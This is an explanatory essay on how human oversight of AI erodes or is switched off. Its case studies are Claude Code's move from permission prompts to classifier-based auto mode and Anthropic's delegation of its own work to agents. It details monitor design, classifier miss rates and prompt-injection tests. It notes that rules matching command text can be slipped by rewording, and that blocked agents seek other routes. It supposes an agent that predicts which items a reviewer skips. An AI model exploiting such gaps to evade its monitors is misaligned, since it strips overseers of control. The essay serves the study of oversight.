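# Losing human oversight of AI by slow erosion or by one actor's switch to autonomy

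## What human oversight is and the two ways it can be lost

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does, judge its decisions and step in when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. However, having a person involved does not guarantee that oversight works. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts oversight as effective only if the person's involvement makes outcomes tangibly better, for instance by preventing harm.

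In one of the EDPS's examples, public job centres in Poland used a program between 2014 and 2019 that sorted job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override the program, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Although a person formally supervised every case, the advisers could do little in practice to change the program's results.

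Organisations differ in how closely they have a person oversee an AI system's decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual scheme: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision gives the most control but takes the most time, and at high volume people end up rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without examining them. A person over the loop can oversee any volume of decisions but notices harm to individuals late. AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little or no instruction between steps, have made the choice harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's users have to pursue their own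 goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while it produces intermediate steps faster than they can meaningfully read them.

### The balanced augmentation world

Some proposals for a safe future with AI depend on this kind of oversight lasting. They favour human augmentation, which means using AI to make people more capable while people still make the decisions. A balanced augmentation world is one where many actors (companies, states, individuals) use AI this way, have roughly similar power, and never let AI decide alone.

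Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued for something close to it. His philosophy of "defensive acceleration" favours technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power out. In *d/acc* (2025), he recommends building AI as tools today instead of highly autonomous agents, then using brain-computer interfaces and similar devices to tighten the feedback between people and machines, and eventually creating a superintelligence that combines the two. He thinks making users legally liable would push developers in this direction, because a system that responds regularly to its user's intent would cause a catastrophe only if the user wanted one. In May 2026, he discussed how technology can preserve human agency in the interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026).

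In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reaches a similar position but relies on prohibition. He locates the danger in the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI so that nobody builds a system with all three at or above the top human level, and he wants to steer the industry towards "Tool AI". In the essay's chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, he says that people should stay centrally involved and not delegate key decisions. Any autonomy a system has should come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe the number. Aguirre also worries about concentrated power, and proposes public development of AI and assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users.

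Neither writer describes the balanced world exactly. Buterin's endgame blurs the line between the person and the tool, and Aguirre's caps would constrain actors without making them equal. But both plans need many actors to hold back at once, which raises the worry that one of them will gain by taking people out of its AI's decisions. Gwern Branwen makes an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an AI that acts by itself will be better at acting than one whose every move a person must approve and execute, so whoever runs it has an advantage. Buterin similarly considers attempts to slow technology down unstable, because whoever "cheats" the most gets ahead. His interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, also includes a scenario in which one developer finds an improvement, uses it to find all the others before anyone else does, and takes over everything.

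Aguirre answers that the prize is an illusion, because such a system would absorb power rather than give it to its owner. An actor benefits from removing its people if it can still steer the AI that replaced them, but if it can't, removing them is a mistake. An actor that doubts Aguirre may make that mistake anyway, and its rivals would face an unsupervised AI whether or not he is right.

### Defection and erosion

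Defection here means a decision by one actor, at a time that can be dated, to let AI decide without human review where others keep that review or a rule requires it. Erosion of oversight is a gradual fall in how much human review changes what an AI system does, without any single decision to end that review. A regulator can also license an operator to remove review openly and in stages, as Utah has done with an AI system that renews prescriptions. Four features distinguish these three possibilities.

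| | Defection | Erosion | Removal under licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a date? | Yes | No | Yes, one for each stage |
| Did someone decide to end review? | Yes, one actor | No, though small decisions such as a higher quota may add up | Yes, the regulator and the operator together |
| Do the rules on paper change? | The actor rewrites its own rules or breaks someone else's | No | Yes, in public |
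| Could an outsider see it? | Often, since approvals stop and reviewers lose their posts | Rarely, since approvals continue | Yes |

The last row matters most for anyone who hopes to enforce a rule. A secretive actor can hide a defection for a while, but an inspector or a former employee can still discover it. Erosion involves no single event to discover. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than their overseers can follow, and warns that it can be under way long before any particular failure draws attention to it. The EDPS adds that a decision is in effect automated once the operator accepts the system's output mainly because the system produced it. An organisation can therefore gradually lose the oversight that a defector gives up all at once, without changing any of its rules.

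Some cases will not fit neatly into either category. The Polish advisers may never have had much influence, and oversight that was ineffective from the start has not eroded. A manager who raises a quota knowing that nobody can meet it by reading the files has arguably made a decision, even if no memo records it.

The two paths also do different harm. Defection by one actor upsets the balance of power. The others still control their own AI, but they now compete with, or live under, someone who can act faster and at lower cost. If oversight erodes at a similar pace everywhere, people lose control in all places at once, but the balance of power may not change. No company or state then gains a sudden advantage for its rivals to object to, and a treaty or regulator focused only on shifts in relative power would miss the loss of control.

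Either way of losing oversight can lead to the harm associated with the other. If rivals copy an actor that switches to autonomy, humans lose control everywhere, as in slow erosion, but faster. If review erodes faster in some places than in others, the actors that review less may pull ahead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will be at a significant competitive disadvantage.

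### Coverage, catch rate and effective review

Rules about oversight usually specify that a person must look. Whether the looking does any good is a separate quantity, and keeping the two apart makes the difference between the paths easier to see. Review coverage is the share of an AI system's decisions that a person looks at before they take effect. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that a reviewer stops, out of those the reviewer sees. Multiplied together they give effective review, the share of all bad proposals that people stop:

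effective review = review coverage × catch rate

Suppose an AI agent in a purchasing department proposes 1,000 payments a day, of which 50 are wrong, and a clerk must approve every one. Coverage is 100%, but at that pace the clerk catches only one bad payment in ten, so effective review is 10% and five bad payments are stopped. If the clerk instead examines a random 250 payments properly and approves the rest unchecked, coverage drops to 25% but the catch rate rises to 80%. Effective review is then 20%, and the clerk stops ten bad payments instead of five.

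The numbers are invented, but specialists expect the pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write, defend and test software, argues that, at high volume, approving every action has a lower effective catch rate than auditing a sample, provided the system works within well-defined limits. The multiplication assumes that the sample is random. A clerk who can tell which payments are risky will do better than 20%, but an agent that can predict which payments the clerk will skip can do more damage. Mitchell and colleagues take this possibility seriously.

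In these terms, a defector sets coverage to zero on a particular day, while erosion mostly lowers the catch rate. If the clerk's catch rate falls from 60% to 10% over two years but every payment still gets a signature, the log looks the same at the end as at the beginning. Someone has to measure the catch rate to detect the fall, for example with a planted-error test, which inserts known errors into the reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer stops. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, and suggest a break, a rotation or retraining for a reviewer who misses an error.

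### Why reviewers stop catching errors

A catch rate can be low from the start because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

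A recent experiment gives some idea of how it works. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 cases out of 25. Those who thought a citation did support it gave up their correct answer in 15 cases out of 23.

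This falls short of blind deference, as Chanda and colleagues stress, and the groups are small. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found an even milder effect. It put automation bias in its purest form at about 7%, and participants were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it seemed to make it more severe. The reassuring results may not carry over to everyday use. The physicians in the dermatology study had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which is one of the safeguards Mitchell and colleagues recommend against bias, and a reviewer working through a queue of finished recommendations does not have it.

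Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar approval requests, most of them harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which sell AI agents, name it as a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause it. Usage data from coding agents show that approvals become more automatic as people gain experience.

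The slowest of these mechanisms is also the oldest in the literature. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of automated factories and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator is then badly placed to do either. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, which people build and keep by applying it. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

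Bainbridge also pointed out that engineers install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it does the job well. When the machine decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Operators also get less practice as the machine improves, so she concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

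Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's factories did not have. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which further weaken the next reviewer's judgement. Much of their evidence on agents is early, and it includes users' own accounts of losing concentration. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise.

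A harder objection is that some of this decay may not matter. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a paper on company law, argues that directors will have less need to supervise machines as the machines become better than people at more tasks, including monitoring. The purchasing example shows why one might agree. With 50 bad payments a day and effective review of 10%, 45 get through. If a better agent makes only five bad payments a day and the bored clerk stops one in fifty, about five get through, and the department is far better off with almost no oversight. But if a faulty update or an attacker pushes the number of bad payments back to 50, the clerk will miss 49 of them, having had almost no practice at finding them.

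## Coding agents: from permission prompts to automatic approval

Coding agents write and run software at a programmer's request. The company that sells one can count how often users approve, refuse or interrupt its actions, so human review is better measured here than almost anywhere else. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user for permission before nearly every step that could do damage. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have started with a second AI model giving the approvals instead. Anthropic says users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

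### How the prompts work and how users loosened them

A user types a request, such as fixing a bug, and the agent carries it out by reading and editing files, fetching web pages and running commands in the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that, under the original default, the agent could read freely but needed explicit approval to edit a file or run a command. Before such an action, Claude Code pauses and shows the command with a short description. The user can approve it once, approve it and not be asked again about similar commands, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent stops unless the user adds a comment explaining why, in which case it continues working with that explanation.

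Permission prompts let a person veto an action before it happens, but they require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Users have several ways to cut that number. The mildest is an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that names commands the agent may run without asking. Choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt writes such a rule, and for a shell command the rule also covers future sessions in the same project. Letting the agent run the project's tests without asking gives up little oversight, but letting it run any Python code gives up nearly all of it, because the agent can then write and run any program.

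Bypass mode goes furthest and removes almost all prompts. Users start it with the flag "dangerously-skip-permissions", and Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the host computer. The first time, the user sees a dialog for accepting responsibility for whatever happens. Once they accept, the dialog normally doesn't appear in later sessions.

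Many users took these routes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed all shell commands and another 43% whose rules for Python or a similar language had nearly the same effect. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

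Human review coverage fell as thousands of people each made a small exception, usually to get rid of an annoying prompt. Nobody at Anthropic or among its customers had decided to end human review. Erosion therefore meant that people reviewed less of the agents' work, as well as paying less attention to what they did review, and the settings files recorded the drop in coverage.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

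Some months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* had reported part of this shift in the company's usage data. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

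Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy as users gain experience. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This interpretation has some merit. Programmers can test software before releasing it and can restore an earlier version of a file, so for most edits, correcting a mistake afterward works as well as blocking it beforehand. Someone who watches the whole run may also notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem, which no single permission prompt would reveal.

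But interrupting an agent is often different from refusing an action. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and smaller shares came from users who had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Most of these interruptions were steering, and though some of the corrections may have averted damage, a count of interruptions doesn't measure how many harmful actions they stopped.

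The rise from 5% to 9% may also have other explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each step. The sample covered people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

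Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Users can't interrupt an agent while they are away, and interrupting it can't undo a deletion that has already happened. Approval in advance therefore matters most for irreversible actions. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% looked irreversible.

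Independent data confirm that users stay involved, at least with the results. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, Claude Code users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. They asked for corrections after about 46% of prompts, once the agent had finished. That second rate was about the same for people who left all the code-writing to the agent. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, and counts those questions as a form of oversight. In *SWE-chat*, however, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted.

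Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the problem and proposes an approach before it edits anything. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The high rejection rate for plans is the strongest evidence that users still read them and exercise judgement.

A rejection rate doesn't measure what share of bad commands users catch. Users may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, and if only 3% of commands were bad, a 3% rejection rate could mean that users caught them all. Reading a plan carefully also protects users only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. To measure how many dangerous commands users approve, someone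 had to plant some and count the approvals.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session in a dedicated test environment, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned this decision. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode.

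The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier let through. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
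| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers alone stopped 143 commands, the classifier alone stopped 937, and the two together stopped 943. Adding the testers to the classifier therefore raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, about 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, about 5%. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

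Fatigue set in within a single session: testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the fall could arise because testers who get through 50 prompts may be faster and less careful than others. Either way, a programmer who works with the agent all day will have passed the fiftieth prompt for most of that day.

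Every tester had the dangerous command on screen and had to answer, so review coverage for those commands was 100%, but effective review was 13.6%. Coverage was lower in ordinary use. If a quarter of sessions run in bypass mode and users elsewhere are as inattentive as the testers, people stop at most about 10% of dangerous commands. Allow-rules would lower that figure further.

Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product and had a commercial reason to welcome the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that a dangerous command in a test environment is harmless. An engineer working with a live customer database has more reason to read the prompts. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, but it's hard to say whether that offset the lack of real stakes. The study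 also compared the classifier only with people clicking through prompts in the usual way, not with reviewers who had been rested, trained or warned. It shows that the classifier beats inattentive review by a very wide margin, but not how it compares with attentive review.

Anthropic supplements the experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. However, users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will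 contain more of the work that can cause serious damage, and some of the gap would appear even if the two methods were equally safe.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation.

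The missed 11% would matter more if agents attempted far more dangerous actions in auto mode than before. The testers let 910 dangerous commands through and the classifier let through 116, so an agent would have to propose about eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode before the total harm matched that of manual review. Users do get more work out of the agent in auto mode, but Anthropic reports an increase of about 25% among business customers, measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for review.

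### What the classifier checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the design. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since programmers can inspect and undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project go to the classifier. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about any action the first one flags, and clears most of the false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

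The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. Human reviewers lack this protection, and a tired one may approve whatever reads smoothly.

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone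 who had been approving every action carefully.

Later tests used other attacks, so their results aren't comparable with the 17%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, with no additional safeguards, was only 0.09%, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package disguised as a routine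 step in running a project's tests.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is meant as a backstop, but human review did badly in the experiment, where testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier had blocked, or 85%. Unlike the testers, a user who has just seen a series of blocks has been warned and may look more carefully, but may equally be annoyed and want the work to continue. In unattended runs, the March design ended the whole process at this point. According to the current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the action and lets the agent continue working.

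In auto mode, users cannot approve certain actions. These "hard denies" cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own. Users can lift softer blocks by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to clean up a project doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the project's history, but an explicit request to overwrite it does. Anthropic has stopped treating a user's "yes" as sufficient for the most damaging category, which makes sense given that the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. But an ordinary user can still run a hard-denied command personally. They can also switch to manual approval with one keystroke and approve the command there, unless an administrator has blocked it separately.

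An organisation can also require human approval for chosen actions. For example, a rule can require a prompt whenever the agent sends code to the shared repository, while the classifier handles everything else. According to the guide, such rules match the text of a command, so the same operation written slightly differently goes through without the prompt.

### A switch with a date

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still described asking before every file write and command as "a safe default", and recommended using the new mode in isolated environments. On 7 August the company announced that auto mode would become the default. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the change took effect a week later for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though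 some were asked once about switching.

Large business customers and those who use the model through a cloud provider at first had to opt in to auto mode. According to the current documentation, interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan and provider, except at organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Their sessions still start with manual approval. Permission prompts now often include an extra option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode.

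In October the default spread beyond programming. An update dated 22 October to Anthropic's August post announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Those apps do a wide range of office work. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record the January launch of Cowork, which brought Claude Code's abilities to tasks other than coding, and its extension in September to ordinary conversations with Claude. Since July, Claude has also been able to send email and manage calendars through a connection to Microsoft's office software, if an administrator consents. However, when Anthropic relaunched its browser assistant in August, *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* promised that Claude would still ask before certain actions, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data.

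Automatic approval can be extended beyond coding more easily than the evidence for it can. The data in the August post are specifically about Claude Code, and according to the February study, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. Unlike code, a sent email can't be reverted to an earlier version.

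Programmers who like auto mode make the same distinction. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed satisfied customers for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, so the sources are favorable to the product. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but returns to approving each step when the agent comments on a colleague's work. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks each action himself when the agent is working on live infrastructure. Some of the actions they reserve for human approval, such as messaging other people, are routine work for an office assistant.

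The change of default is better described as erosion that ended in a switch than as a defection. Users had been loosening the prompts for months, and those who still answered them had mostly stopped reading them. Anthropic then cited that decay as its reason for taking the person out of routine decisions. The change did resemble a defection in that it had a date and one company made the decision. But no rule required Anthropic's users to approve each command, and Anthropic was not abandoning a practice that its rivals had kept, since OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, already had an automatic review mode, which Trajectory Labs tested alongside auto mode. Users can also switch back at any time. A regulator watching only for the switch would have noticed it in August 2026, when little effective review was left.

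### Repair the reviewer or replace the reviewer

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues observe that people stop paying attention to what they approve, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that if overseeing an agent makes people worse at it, developers should change the agent's design and organisations using it should change how reviewers work.

The proposed remedies fall into six groups. The first adds friction at well-chosen moments, for instance by asking users at a high-stakes step what evidence would change their mind. Better decision design would ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. The agent would complete a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, after software had checked whatever needs no judgement. Monitoring would track whether review gets quicker while approvals stay constant, and whether people ask for more information as the stakes rise.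 Training would include regular practice at the task without AI. Scheduling would include breaks and rotation between tasks. Role design would give the job to someone who has the expertise to do it and doesn't benefit from approving the work.

A lone programmer using Claude Code does not meet the last condition, because the person judging whether a command is safe also wants the feature finished. Other remedies fit Claude Code well. The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that people do examine a decision when it is large enough to be worth their time. Auto mode followed by human inspection of a finished pull request closely resembles the combination of automated checks and batch review that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, which protects the inspection step.

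This would be a good exchange if people read the pull requests. Neither the February study nor the August experiment measured how many planted errors people would catch when reviewing them. Zhou once started an agent at ten in the evening, and it worked until five and left three pull requests for the morning. A reviewer in that position has seen none of the steps and has to work out what the agent did from the three results. Anthropic presents the extra output as a benefit, but it also gives someone more to review. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

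Auto mode also weakens a safeguard, the agent's own pauses for clarification. In February, Anthropic called these pauses an important kind of oversight and urged other developers to train their models to make them. According to the documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly relies on them. This probably brings people back into the work less often. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

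The two sides disagree most about what human reviewers are still needed for. Anthropic's case is strongest for routine commands, which the classifier reviews much better than people do and without fatigue. In February the company had already advised policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily adding safety, and the experiment supports this. But it still wants people to review high-stakes changes and to take over when the classifier keeps blocking actions. Both tasks require someone who can recognise a dangerous command and is in the habit of checking, a skill Bainbridge expected automation to erode. Mitchell and colleagues would add that the classifier can't be the final safeguard unless AI systems become far more reliable than anyone has shown them to be. The classifier is normally a Claude model, so a flaw common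 to Anthropic's models could affect both the agent and its reviewer.

These remedies have problems too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how long employees take over each approval is workplace surveillance, and they cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Employees also soon learn to game a measure that affects their jobs. Any added friction would have to be good enough that Claude Code's users didn't switch it off, which they could easily do. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether, and a quarter of all sessions were already in bypass mode by June.

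Much of the support for the remedies comes from research on other kinds of automation, and they still need testing on people who supervise agents for hours at a time. Anthropic's experiment could have included another group of testers who got a break every 30 prompts or had commands grouped into a few larger decisions. That would have shown how much of the gap between 13.6% and 89% comes from the way the software requests approval.

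## AI companies handing their own work to AI agents

Anthropic's employees use Claude in their work, which for many of them is building the next Claude. Human oversight could fail there if staff slowly lose track of what the agents are making, or if the company becomes the single developer that, in the 80,000 Hours scenario, uses AI to improve AI until no rival can catch up. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) examined how much work the company now gives to agents. They think Anthropic could be an early indicator of how AI will change work elsewhere.

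A year earlier, Anthropic's staff delegated much less. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They used Claude for far more than that, but supervised it and checked the results. At the time, Claude Code typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, twice as many as six months earlier.

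### What the study measured

Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, logs of AI use, output counts for several jobs, staff surveys, message and calendar data and interviewers' score sheets. They also interviewed 17 employees. Many of the figures come from logs or an automatic classifier, so they depend heavily on definitions. Park (2026) sets these out in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study.

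The best-known figure compares the hours worked by agents and employees. Agent hours include the time that agents and their sub-agents spend in interactive sessions that an employee started, excluding waits longer than 30 minutes. Employee hours are headcount multiplied by 40 hours a week. Agent hours passed employee hours in the spring of 2026, and by August agents worked six hours for every employee hour. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1.

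The ratio is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. Ten sub-agents running for an hour count as ten hours, whether or not they do as much as a person would in ten hours. Employees at a fast-growing company probably work more than 40 hours a week. If the shorter waits count as agent hours, part of the six hours is idle time. On the other hand, the figure leaves out agents that run without an employee starting them.

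By the study's count, engineers also made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so Wilmers and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from the effect of growth. They compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and dated adoption to the first month in which someone ran at least five agent sessions. They followed each engineer over time and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Engineers added much more code after they adopted agents. However, someone who is about to start a large project has more reason to adopt an agent, and would have written more code anyway. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's warning that "tool adoption is not random".

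### More output than anyone can read

The figure most relevant to oversight is the time employees would need to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, even non-technical staff would need about half the work week to read it all. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a blog post by an engineer who writes about software failures, gives the hours by department. The last column here is calculated from those hours.

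| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Most that one person could read in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | All of it |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | All of it |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

An engineer who did nothing but read would get through less than a tenth of the text. Review coverage can still be higher because it is a share of decisions, not words. Much of what an agent writes is commentary on intermediate steps, which an engineer can skip, reading only the finished code.

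But the number of finished changes has grown too. Neely (2026), in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*, relays figures from Anthropic's engineering blog. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. The company has over 3,500 employees, of whom 56% are technical, so that is roughly 15 changes a day for each technical employee. Reviewing each change for ten minutes would take two and a half hours a day. People could do that, but it would leave them little time for the work agents can't do, and ten minutes is short for a change nobody on the team wrote.

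Coverage therefore has to fall unless something filters the output first. With a filter, what matters is the share of bad changes that reach a person:

effective review = share of bad changes passed to a person × catch rate

Suppose a filter sends 10% of changes to human reviewers, who stop 80% of the bad ones they see. If that 10% contains nine in ten of all bad changes, the reviewers stop 72% of all bad changes, compared with 8% if the filter picked changes at random. If it contains only half of the bad changes, they stop 40%. The reviewers' workload is the same in both cases, and they can't tell from their own queue how many bad changes the filter missed. To find out, someone has to examine a random sample of the changes that the filter let through without review.

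At Anthropic, agents already do much of the filtering. Hochstein describes employees who have one agent review another's work, and an agent that sorts the requests other agents send to people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) covers the team behind Claude Code, where Claude writes roughly 90% of the code. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, a pace that implies automated reviewers. The team also says that nobody has a complete mental model of the program. That was true of large programs long before AI, but a person had usually written each part.

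### Waiting for people

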